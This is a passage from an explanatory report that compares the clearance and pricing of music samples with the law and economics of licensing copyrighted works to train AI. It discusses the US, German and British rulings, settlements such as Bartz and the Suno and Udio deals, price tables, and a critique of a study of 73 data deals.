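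Mills reports that lawyers in later suits already cite the sum per work as a benchmark for damages, but it is a poor guide to the price of a training licence. Anthropic paid because it had downloaded pirated books, and in return the owners gave up their claims over its past conduct. They did not permit it to train on their books in future, and they kept any claims over what Claude produces.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

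Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the same court, decided a suit against Meta by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He said these authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one.

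The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but in tests it never produced more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. He thought market dilution was the argument that could win. Copyright owners suffer this loss when a model trained on their works produces so many competing works that their own sell less, even if no output copies them.

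Suppose 100 spy novelists together sell 10,000 books a month, an average of 100 each. If machine-written spy novels take 3,000 of those sales, the novelists' average falls to 70. None of them could point to a machine-written book that copied their plot or sentences, so they would lose an ordinary infringement case.

A good objection to counting this loss is that copyright has never forbidden a young novelist to learn the trade by reading John le Carré, though the novelist may then take sales from him. Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren relied on this reasoning. Chhabria thought Alsup had overlooked how much more a model can produce than a person. Anyone using a model can generate countless books in a fraction of the time a person needs to write one, and the developer made this possible by copying the authors' books.

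It is also hard to say what any one author lost. Llama would probably write spy novels just as well without training on a particular thriller. But the fourth fair use factor lets a judge ask what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and a model trained on no thrillers might be much worse at writing them. Chhabria expected the damage to vary. It might barely affect famous writers but prevent an unknown one from finding enough readers to keep writing. Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

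Ross's search engine produced no new text, so it couldn't dilute a market in this way. Trade bodies for record labels and music publishers still raised the argument in that case, with later suits in mind. In a brief quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026), they said that AI tracks "flood streaming platforms" and "dilute royalty pools". Many streaming services divide a pool of money among rights owners by share of plays, so each play of an AI track leaves a little less for the other owners.

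The brief cited the streaming service Deezer, which said in November 2025 that it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 34 percent of all new tracks. By July 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day. These are counts of uploads, and a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. To prove dilution, labels would need to show how many plays AI tracks had taken from their own artists.

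News publishers may have to rely on dilution as well. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that because nobody can own facts, publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

### The circularity problem

Suppose a publisher charges $1 million for permission to train on its books, and a developer trains on them without paying. The publisher says it has lost $1 million. But if the training is fair use, the developer never owed the fee, and the publisher has lost nothing it was entitled to. The reasoning is circular, because a judge is supposed to consider harm when deciding whether the copying was fair, but can't know whether the lost fee counts as harm until that is decided.

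Counting every lost fee would make the fourth factor useless, because everyone who copies without permission avoids some fee. Even a critic who quotes two lines of a novel could have paid for them. The federal appeals court in New York has found two ways to limit this problem.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost licensing fees, but said judges should consider only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The market for photocopying licenses met that test because publishers had set up a clearing house where a company could buy permission.

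In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small reproductions of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The posters' owner pointed out that it sold licences for such uses, and the publisher had paid other owners for pictures in the same book. The court still didn't count the lost fee against the publisher, because it considered the use transformative and held that an owner can't take control of a transformative use just by offering to license it.

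Judges Alsup and Chhabria thought training was transformative, so they did not count lost licensing fees, while Judge Bibas counted them because he thought Ross's use was not transformative. Much of the apparent disagreement over licensing markets is therefore about the first fair use factor, which considers whether a use is transformative.

Owners reply that a market for training data now exists. Developers have bought licences from news publishers, record labels and others, including some that had sued them. The U.S. Copyright Office also thinks that lost fees should count against a developer where licences are available or likely to be. The licence sales are a good answer to Ross's claim that nobody buys such material, and they make training more like the photocopying in *Texaco*.

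Licensing deals don't resolve the circularity problem, because people sometimes pay for things the law would let them use for free. A developer may buy a licence to end a lawsuit, or to get clean files or paywalled articles. EPMD paid Eric Clapton $10,000 though no court had decided they owed it. The best evidence of a real market would be a developer that already had lawful copies, faced no lawsuit and still paid for permission to train on them.

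The music publishers Concord, Universal Music Publishing Group and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of at least 500 songs. They asked for an early order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the publishers wanted her to recognise a licensing market for training before it was settled whether training needed a licence.

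### Germany and Britain

European courts have focused on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that the model must contain the lyrics, and that this was legally a copy even though the lyrics existed there only as numerical weights.

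OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining. The judges held that the exception did not cover memorised lyrics, because keeping a song in retrievable form goes beyond analysing it. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who requested it. The judgment was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, said that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, but it still argued that the model was an illegal copy brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, finding that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store any photographs.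 Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over images that carried imitations of its watermark, and the judge later let it appeal the copyright ruling.

The rulings differ partly because GEMA could show the Munich judges whole passages of lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. The London ruling gives developers an incentive to train abroad, because doing so can avoid British copyright claims over training. Under the Munich ruling, a developer may still be liable in Germany if its model has memorised German songs, wherever it trained the model. Samplers couldn't avoid claims by copying abroad, because the sample was on every record they sold.

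### Lawsuits without a final answer

The best-known suits against OpenAI were still unresolved in late October 2026, according to Mills. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 with novelists including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, and *The New York Times* followed in December. The newspaper says OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word, a kind of claim the plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't make. OpenAI answers that its training is fair use and that its products don't replace newspapers.

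Universal and Sony were still suing the AI music company Suno in September 2026. Warner, which had sued with them, settled in November 2025 and signed a licence. Suno does not deny the copying, so the dispute is about whether it was fair use. The *Ross* decision does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the case, but the labels can use its reasoning. Suno trains on recorded music to make more recorded music, and some of its customers might otherwise have bought or licensed a song.

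Other owners now focus on how developers obtained the works. In January 2026 the music publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic, alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs and asking for over $3 billion. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of scraping their sites and getting around technical protections, which can be illegal in itself under American law. Both claims could survive a ruling that training is fair use.

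### Compared with the pressure on samplers

Under Alsup's ruling, it matters a great deal whether the developer bought a copy of the work. A company that buys a second-hand book for $10 and scans it may train on it without asking the author. Buying Gilbert O'Sullivan's record would not have helped Biz Markie, because *Grand Upright* concerned what he put on his own album. If other courts agree with Alsup, developers will have a strong reason to buy copies from booksellers but much less reason to pay authors.

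American courts have also threatened AI products less than they threatened sampled records. Duffy's injunction took Markie's album out of the shops, and a later court did the same to *Ready to Die*. Anthropic paid far more than any sampler, but it kept selling Claude, and it announced $13 billion of new investment a few days before the size of the settlement became public. The Munich court did order OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, but a developer may be able to comply with such an order by filtering its model's output.

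Sample owners had to notice a borrowed sound and bring their own lawsuits. AI developers face the added danger of a single suit on behalf of many owners, as when three authors sued Anthropic on behalf of the owners of nearly half a million books. A developer that expects to pay $3,100 per work if it loses such a case, and thinks it has a one in five chance of losing, should be willing to spend up to $620 per book on licensing in advance, including the cost of finding the owner. If the book adds less value than that to the model, the developer would do better to leave it out.

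That calculation applies only to owners who can claim statutory damages. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but many were duplicates, and the class covered only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Most people who write blogs or post on forums have never registered anything. They would have to prove their actual losses, which might be a few cents for a single post, so a developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit from them.

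## How a sample is cleared and priced

### Finding the owners

A musician who wants a licence must first write down the sample's song, performer, writers and label, and where the passage falls in both tracks. Some producers can't do this. Baauer's 2012 track "Harlem Shake", a number one in the US, opens with a sampled voice that Baauer said came from the internet, "I don't even know where". A year later, Baauer hadn't received any money from the track.

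The musician next has to find out who owns the recording and the composition. The entertainment lawyer Fowlkes (2026), in *How to Clear a Sample*, uses Toni Braxton's "He Wasn't Man Enough" as an example. LaFace Records, which released the song, no longer exists, so a request for the recording right goes to the clearance department of its former parent company, Sony Music. The composition has four writers. Two American collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI, have public databases that list the writers and their publishers. ASCAP accounts for 28 percent of the song and BMI for the other 72 percent. Neither society licenses samples, so the musician has to reach terms with each publisher. Fowlkes names BMG, Sony/ATV and Universal.

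That search is easy because everyone involved is well known, but Chris Dampier, then head of publishing at the music distributor TuneCore, told DJBooth (2020) that no single database lists every owner and that the public ones are often out of date. Every owner has to agree, however small their share. Dampier warned that someone with one or two percent of a song may turn up at the last minute and make unreasonable demands.

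### Getting two quotes

Most owners want to hear the new track before they decide, and labels and publishers often consult the original performer or writer. When DJ Khaled wanted to sample "Layla" for a 2021 album, the request went to Eric Clapton himself.

Many musicians pay a clearance firm to do this work. Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who runs DMG Clearances, has cleared samples since 1990, for Drake and Kendrick Lamar among others. The price list in the firm's *Sample Services*, last updated in March 2025, divides the job into two stages. For $350 per right, the firm researches the owners, sends the requests, negotiates, and follows up until it has a quote. If the client accepts, the firm charges another $500 per right to confirm the terms, obtain the formal licences and pass on the payments. Clearing both rights in one sample therefore costs $1,700, plus whatever the owners charge.

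DMG charges $850 for a single right, which would be too much for an AI developer. A one in five chance of losing a case like *Bartz* would justify spending at most $620 per book.

The two stages help the musician, who can see both quotes before accepting either. Corrado (2019) explains in *Care for a Sample?* that once one owner has agreed, the other can ask for more, because a musician who has already paid for one right will pay more to get the second.

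### Signing and crediting

The written licence also limits what the musician can do with the new song. The music lawyer Passman (1998) warned that owners often gave permission only for records and promotional videos. A musician who later wanted to put the song in a film had to go back to the owners, who could charge again or refuse. Publishers sometimes asked to help administer the new song, which would let them block other licences for it.

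Narrow wording in a clearance can cause trouble decades later. *How using samples can bankrupt artists* (Jolly, 2019) reports that De La Soul found their sample clearances for their early albums did not cover digital release. Those albums did not reach streaming services until 2023.

The writers of the sampled song normally become co-writers of the new one. The sampled performer has no such claim and has to bargain for a credit. The rapper 310babii listed James Brown as a featured artist on "Bad", which put Brown on a Billboard chart for the first time in over thirty years. Billboard's *'There Are No Rules'* explains that a featured credit is worth bargaining for because plays of the new song on Spotify can then count towards the older artist's monthly listeners.

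### Why labels want a promise

A label can be liable for a sample it knows nothing about, so labels make artists promise that every sample is cleared. The music law firm McPherson LLP explained in an article from about 2006 that the producer, artist, label, distributor and shops may all be infringing, even if nobody told them about the sample. If the artist broke that promise, the label can try to recover its losses from the artist.

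Artists also have a reason to hide samples, because labels usually take the cost of clearance out of the artist's royalties. Staff at labels and publishers told Norek in 2003 that artists and producers quite often hid samples to avoid paying for them (*You Can't Sing without the Bling*). Labels then had to stop production or pull finished albums from shops.

The promise is harder on an artist who doesn't know where the music came from. The producer Poli Paul bought an obscure album of South American folk music and looped twelve seconds of it to make "Dip It Low". Christina Milian recorded the song for Island Def Jam. She and her mother remembered asking Poli whether his tracks contained samples and being told no, but he did not remember the conversation.

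Poli told the label about the sample when he delivered the album. The label hired an experienced clearance agent, who made several failed attempts before having one short phone call with Thomas Turino, the sampled musician. Meanwhile, the label paid studio musicians to record a replacement, but it mistakenly released a mix containing both the replacement and the sample. Turino's son recognised the music.

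Turino and his bandmates sued the label, the producer and the lyricist, and later Milian. According to McPherson LLP, whose account strongly favours Milian, the band had earned $700 from its whole album and was seeking several million dollars. Milian had received nothing from sales of the song, because she still owed the label several million dollars in advances and costs.

### Asking late

Dampier told DJBooth that "all leverage is lost" once a record is on sale with an uncleared sample. DMG also charges more at that point. Its fee is $550 per right for the first stage, or $1,500 per song for each stage if an owner has already made a claim.

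A musician is in a weak bargaining position even before release if the song depends on the sample. Owners want to hear the new track, so the musician has to make most of it before asking. By then the producer may have built the melody, vocals and arrangement around the sample, and taking it out would mean losing the song. Dampier advises leaving plenty of time and being ready to remove the sample. A musician who does both can turn down a bad offer.

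"Old Town Road" was already a hit when its Nine Inch Nails sample came into question. The band had released the sampled track under a licence that let anyone remix it free for non-commercial use. According to Dampier, Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross settled for half of the new song when they could have asked for all of it.

### From flat fees to shares of the song

Owners rarely publish what they charge, so most known prices are estimates from lawyers and others who negotiate them.

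| Date of estimate | Recording right | Composition right |
|---|---|---|
| Early deals (McPherson LLP) | One payment of $500–1,000 for most samples | Same range |
| 1997 (Passman) | One payment of $1,500–5,000, or $25,000 and more for a well-known song or a large use | About the same for a minor use; otherwise usually 10–20% of the new song, up to 50% for a whole melody |
| 2003 (Norek) | $1,500 for three seconds used once; $1,500–5,000 if looped; tens of thousands for longer loops | 15–66% of the new song, plus an advance |
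| About 2006 (McPherson LLP) | Advance of $2,000–15,000, plus 2–7 cents a copy | Usually 15–50% of the new song |
| 2020 (DJBooth) | Up to $10,000, plus 1.5–10% of income | $1,000–3,000, plus 25–50% of the new song |
| 2026 (Fowlkes) | $2,000–10,000, plus 3–10% in royalties | $2,000–10,000, plus up to 50% of the new song |

The upfront price of an ordinary sample has risen less than it seems. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so Passman's $1,500 to $5,000 would be about $3,000 to $10,000 today, close to Fowlkes's range. Some of Fowlkes's figures may be older than 2026, since the article still uses the name Sony/ATV, which the publisher dropped in 2021. The larger change is that owners now expect continuing income on top of the fee. Recording owners have also moved from charging cents per copy to charging a percentage of income, probably because streaming services don't sell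 copies.

An owner who sold a sample outright for $500 earned nothing more if the new record became a hit. Taking a share of the song avoids that mistake. It can also help a musician who has little cash, and Fowlkes suggests offering a larger share in return for a lower fee. But the musician permanently gives up part of the song, including income from radio, films and later cover versions.

### How fame and length change the price

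According to Menell, the price can depend on how long the sample is, whether the musician loops it, whether it comes from the chorus or the background, and how easily listeners recognise it. It can also depend on how famous both artists are and what offence the new song might cause. Menell reproduces a table of likely prices from McLeod and DiCola's 2011 book, based on a licensing lawyer's figures and their own interviews. The per-copy rates in the last two rows below come from Corrado's account of the same table. Each cell gives the price of the recording right, then the price of the composition right as a payment or a share of the new song.

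| Profile of sampled work | Small use | Moderate use | Extensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0–500; nothing | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% |
| Medium | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% |
| High | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% | $25,000 or 10¢ a copy; 50% or co-ownership |
| Famous | $50,000 or 12¢ a copy; 100% | Same | Same |
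| Superstar | $100,000 or 15¢ a copy; 100% | Same | Same |

In the first three rows, sampling a work one level more famous raises the price by the same amount as using one level more of it. A small piece of a high-profile song costs the same as an extensive piece of an obscure one. For the most famous works, length doesn't affect the price, so a musician can't save money by taking only a second or two.

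The choice between a flat fee and a payment per copy depends on expected sales. In the first three rows, the two cost the same somewhere between 200,000 and 300,000 copies. A musician who expects to sell more than that should prefer the flat fee, but an owner who also expects higher sales will want to be paid per copy.

Corrado applies the table to two hits whose terms are private. Kanye West's "Good Life" uses six notes from Michael Jackson's "P.Y.T.", which Corrado estimates cost $50,000 to $100,000 for the recording, plus 100 percent of the new composition. Jason Derulo's "Whatcha Say" uses the chorus of Imogen Heap's "Hide and Seek" as its own chorus, which Corrado estimates cost $15,000 to $25,000, plus 40 to 50 percent of the composition. The six notes may therefore have cost more than the entire chorus.

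Deals with known terms fit the table only roughly. Steely Dan reportedly wanted $115,000 and all of the publishing income for the use of "Black Cow" in Lord Tariq and Peter Gunz's 1997 hit "Deja Vu (Uptown Baby)", and Fowlkes says the band's two members are the hit's only credited writers. Those terms are very close to the superstar price. Reznor and Ross, however, took only half of "Old Town Road". Sting reportedly took 85 percent of Juice WRLD's "Lucid Dreams", which Fowlkes says replays "Shape of My Heart" without sampling the recording.

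### One sample at two levels of sales

Suppose a musician releases a single in 2003 with one looped sample. The label that owns the sampled recording wants 5 cents a copy, with $5,000 in advance. The sampled song's publisher wants half of the new song.

Norek explains how publishers worked out their own advance. At the time, a song earned its writers and publishers 8 cents for each copy sold. Publishers typically assumed sales of 100,000 copies, so the advance for a half share was:

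100,000 × $0.08 × 50% = $4,000

If both advances count towards later royalties, neither owner receives anything more until the single has sold 100,000 copies.

| | 10,000 copies sold | 500,000 copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| Recording owner receives | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Publisher receives | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| Cost per copy | 90 cents | 9 cents |

The sample costs ten times as much per copy on the less successful single. This supports Norek's observation that a record selling under 10,000 copies almost never earns back the cost of clearing a sample. On the hit, the sample is affordable, but the new song's writers lose $20,000 of the $40,000 the song earns from sales.

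The cost also depends on whether the contract counts advances towards later royalties. Dampier said in 2020 that publishers' advances did not count. If that applied to both advances here, the musician would pay an extra $900 at the lower level of sales and $9,000 at the higher one.

### Refusal and delay

A$AP Rocky's *Don't Be Dumb* is a recent example of an album delayed by sample clearance, though the evidence is thinner than some accounts suggest. Rocky announced it in December 2022 and later set a release date of 30 August 2024. Eight days before that date, he blamed "leaks & sample clearances" for the delay in a post reproduced by The Needle Drop (2024). In the same post, also quoted in BBC Newsbeat's *Rapper A$AP Rocky apologises to fans for album delay*, he said he wanted to make "the best album ever".

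That September, Rocky explained the delay more fully in Complex's *ASAP Rocky Blames 'Don't Be Dumb' Delay on Being a Perfectionist*. He mainly blamed leaks and "clearance stuff", but he also liked to keep revising. Complex later reported that shops appeared to be cancelling orders for the vinyl edition. The album came out on 16 January 2026 and went to number one in the US.

Yoon, in *The "Veto Power" of Fragments*, calls this a "multi-year hostage situation" and blames recording owners' absolute power to refuse. But Rocky names no sample, owner, price or refusal, and he gives other reasons for the delay. His statements are good evidence that clearance helped push the album past August 2024, but they don't show how much of the next sixteen months' delay it caused.

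Yoon also puts too much blame on recording owners. The compulsory licence for cover versions does not let a rapper put part of an old composition into a new song, so publishers can refuse too. In Audiomack's *The Importance of Clearing Samples* (2021), Mannis-Gardner said the usual obstacle was getting the consent of the original writer or performer, whom labels and publishers consult before they agree.

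Clearance can take a long time even when the owners are willing. Freddie Gibbs and Madlib needed more than a year to clear the dozens of samples on their album *Bandana*.

Owners seem to refuse fairly few requests from musicians who can pay. Mannis-Gardner said that owners turned down 9 or 10 percent of requests during the pandemic, the highest rate in her firm's history. That figure excludes everyone who gave up before the firm contacted an owner. When smaller artists enquire, the firm sends them its fees and an estimate of what the owners will charge, and about 90 percent reply that they don't have the money.

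## How training rights are bought in direct deals

### What a training licence covers

A musician who clears a sample asks for a few seconds of one song, and the owner can usually hear the new track before answering. An AI developer typically wants a whole catalogue for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the owner has to decide without knowing what the model will produce. The contract therefore limits what the developer may do.

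Ezel's *AI Training Data License Agreement*, a template contract, has blanks for the main choices the two sides make. They list the files and state whether the developer may use them for pretraining (the first, broad round of training), fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), testing or retrieval. They can restrict the licence to one named model, one line of business or one territory, and they decide whether it is exclusive. If the licence covers only one model, the developer must pay again to train the next one, much as a musician must pay again when a song with a cleared sample is used in a film.

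Publishers want to know what products a developer plans to build so they can compare the new use with what they already earn from reprints and excerpts. Developers resist strict limits because their plans keep changing. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, adds that some developers offer to license only "access to" the works. Smith, the top lawyer at a trade group for news publishers, calls this a hedge that lets a developer pay for files without conceding that it needed permission to train on them.

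That hedge makes it hard to tell what a publicised deal covers. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that several well-known "training" deals are more about reliable delivery of content for retrieval than about training. For example, Google pays Reddit a reported $60 million a year, but Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could never have sued Google for infringing it. Google must have been paying for something else, such as a dependable feed.

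The contract also has to cover what happens when the licence ends, because a model keeps what it has learned after the developer returns the files. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a memo by a lawyer who negotiates for developers, recommends time-limited access to the files but a permanent right to use any model trained during the licence. Without that right, the developer might no longer have clear permission to use the model. A Microsoft template also separates access to the data from rights to the model. The developer gets the data for one year by default and must release the trained model as open source, so the data's owner gets a usable model in return.

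Owners can also ask for a right to have their work removed. Terms.Law's *AI and data licensing* describes a contract for an image archive that allowed three responses to a removal request: stripping out identifying details, suppressing the images' influence on the model, and retraining the model from the start. The contract divided the cost according to the response. Full retraining can be so expensive that an owner who has to pay for it may never use the right.

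If the developer pays a lump sum or a fee per title, the owner knows what it will receive but earns nothing more if the model succeeds, as with a flat fee for a sample. A share of revenue rises and falls with the developer's sales, and the owner has to rely on the developer's accounts. An owner can also take equity in the developer. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and $5.4 billion in June 2026, so equity taken at the earlier price would have roughly doubled in value. The published terms of the Suno and Udio deals do not include equity.

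### Universal and Udio

Universal Music Group, the largest record company, was the first of the three major labels to settle with an AI music generator it had sued. In late October 2025, Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) announced a payment to end the lawsuit, along with licences for Universal's recordings and the songs it publishes. Universal could therefore license both the recording and the composition for many songs at once, but where a song had several publishers, it could license only its own share of the composition.

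Udio agreed to train a new model on licensed music and build a subscription service around it, which the two companies planned to launch in 2026. In the meantime, it could keep its existing product running as a "walled garden", where users could make and play songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio stopped downloads at once, and Newsday reported a backlash and an apparent exodus of users. Neither company has published the sum Udio paid, but as part of the deal Udio also gave up downloads, which its customers cared about.

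Warner signed with Udio three weeks later. That deal also covers both recordings and compositions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025).

### Warner and Suno

Within days, Warner also settled with Suno, on looser terms. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw the old ones. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, but paying subscribers could download a limited number each month and buy more. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said Warner signed because Suno was "rapidly scaling, both in users and monetization", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*.

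Download limits help keep AI-generated songs out of the streaming services' royalty pools. The threat to those pools may still be small. Kyncl told investors in August 2026 that AI-generated songs make up more than half of daily uploads to Deezer but only 1 to 3 percent of listening (Music Business Worldwide, *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*).

Under the Warner deal, artists and songwriters decide whether Suno's users can make new songs with their names, voices, likenesses and compositions. That choice concerns the model's output, and Suno may still have trained on the recordings of a performer who refuses. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could keep theirs out. Suno said it had no part in choosing the songs.

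Suno released its licensed models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired its older models the same day, as its settlement with Warner required. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) calls v6 a joint development with Warner, BMG and Believe. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its earlier models, none of it from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026).

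It is less clear whose music went into v6. Suno named three partners: Warner, the German-owned music company BMG, and Believe, a French distributor that owns TuneCore. But Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno had trained v6 on Warner's music and user data, and was only now adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Believe had announced its deal a day before the launch. Brody told Axios that Suno shares revenue with the owners but would not give the terms.

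Suno uses "user data" to mean records of what people liked. Each time someone asks for a song, Suno makes two versions and notes which one the user prefers. Until September, models trained on unlicensed recordings made both versions. Axios reported that Suno carried over technical lessons and preferences from those models, so the company kept some of what it had gained from the unlicensed music even after retiring them.

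Nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony filed a second suit covering another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. A producer who replaces a sample with a studio performance can play the new record to anyone who doubts it, but Suno would have to open its files to show what it used to train v6.

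Suno's example also suggests that a developer with an infringing model may be able to stay in business while it replaces the model. Suno replaced its models, but Warner let it run the old ones for more than nine months after they signed, and Suno raised over $400 million in that time. A record company that had to recall an album could not keep selling it while preparing a replacement.

### Who has signed and who is still suing

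A company may license one developer while suing another. Warner's publishing arm, Warner Chappell, joined Sony Music Publishing in suing Anthropic in August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). Sony has settled with neither music generator, and in July it sued Udio for a second time, as Moon reported in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (2026). In early December 2026 the three major music groups stood as follows.

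| Music group | Udio | Suno | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Licensed in October 2025 | Suing since June 2024 | Publishing arm suing since October 2023 |
| Warner | Licensed in November 2025 | Licensed in November 2025 | Publishing arm suing since August 2026 |
| Sony | Suing since June 2024 | Suing since June 2024 | Publishing arm suing since August 2026 |

Smaller owners are divided too. BMG and Believe have signed licenses with Suno, but the publisher Round Hill sued Suno in August 2026, saying that damages could exceed $1 billion and that it did not intend to settle. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued Suno, and Germany's GEMA won a ruling against it in Munich on 31 July. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in November.

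Another publisher, Reservoir, sued Suno and Anthropic in October over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). Warner labels released most of Madonna's hits, so a licence from Warner might give a developer the recordings. The developer would still need permission for any of those compositions that Reservoir controls, just as a sampler needs permission for both the recording and the composition of each song.

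### A news deal and a book deal

The music companies have kept their prices private, but some prices for text are public. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI for about $250 million over five years. Nothing made public suggests that the payments rise if OpenAI uses the articles more or earns more from them. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has since signed with Meta for up to $50 million a year. The OpenAI deal averages about the same amount per year, so News Corp has sold similar rights to two rival developers at about the same price.

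Other news publishers get much less than News Corp. Tobitt cites estimates that OpenAI's deals with the publishers of the *Times of India* and the *Indian Express* could be worth $5 million and $3 million a year. A developer can train on an archive once, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs fresh articles every day. These deals may pay for both, and for avoiding a lawsuit from a company that is willing to sue. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the difference in price doesn't show that News Corp's articles are ten times as useful for training as the *Times of India*'s.

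In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 for each older title they let a technology company use to train AI. The company, which press reports identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, and HarperCollins would keep the other half. HarperCollins had to ask each author because, as the Authors Guild explains, a standard publishing contract covers the book and excerpts from it and leaves all other rights with the author. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, told Publishers Weekly (2024) that HarperCollins had agreed the deal was a one-off that set no precedent.

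The contract also limited what the finished model could show. The Bookseller reported that users would be unable to get more than 200 consecutive words, or more than 5 percent of the book. The 200-word limit is fairly generous, about four times the longest passage Llama produced in the *Kadrey* tests. The buyer promised not to scrape text from pirate sites.

At $5,000, each title cost more than the roughly $3,100 a book that Anthropic later paid to settle *Bartz*, and far more than a second-hand copy, which Judge Alsup's ruling would let a developer buy and scan. The HarperCollins buyer signed before the ruling and the settlement, when the legal risk was harder to judge, and it also got clean files of books it wanted. The price per book would probably be lower for a large library. Licensing all 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement at $5,000 each would cost about $2.4 billion, and the licences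 would expire after three years.

Owners of very large collections accept far less per work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a deal in which the picture library Freepik licensed about 200 million images for around $6 million. It also lists a multiyear $10 million deal in which the music library SourceAudio gave AI companies access to millions of tracks whose rights it had already cleared.

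| Deal | Works | Reported price | Price per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, 2024 | Selected non-fiction books | $5,000 a title for three years | $5,000 |
| SourceAudio, 2025 | Millions of music tracks | $10 million over several years | $5 or less |
| Freepik, 2024 | About 200 million images | About $6 million | 2–4 cents |

None of these deals was exclusive. At SourceAudio's price, a developer can copy an entire track for a few dollars, while a few seconds of one recording can cost a sampling musician thousands. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SourceAudio supplies background music for film and television rather than famous hits. But even an obscure sample usually costs far more than $5, since the musician needs that particular recording and a developer can easily do without any one track.

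### What 73 deals can and cannot show

The broadest published evidence on these deals comes from Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They collected 73 deals made between 2016 and 2025 from press reports, company announcements and public filings, and compared their list with others. For each deal, they recorded the buyer, the seller, the type of data, any price, and whether the data's creators would get a share. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals. News was the most common type of data, with 26 deals, followed by images with 16.

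Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with contributors, and 57 have no disclosed price. Jia and colleagues total the disclosed prices at $677.3 million and say that creators' documented royalties round to zero. They conclude that companies holding large collections take most of the money.

The figures can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Most of the contracts are secret, so a deal that doesn't mention a revenue share may still include one. The only creator payment in the comparison is $2,500, the amount one author receives for one HarperCollins book. The comparison sets this against the full value of the other deals, without multiplying it by the number of books. The payment also isn't a royalty in the usual sense, because the author gets half of a fixed fee and no share of the revenue from the model.

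The total is also unreliable. It includes all five years of News Corp's deal with OpenAI ($250 million, or 37 percent of the total) but only one year of Reddit's deal with Google ($60 million). The list also includes four entries marked as litigation. In at least three of these, including *The New York Times* and OpenAI, the two sides had not agreed on a licence.

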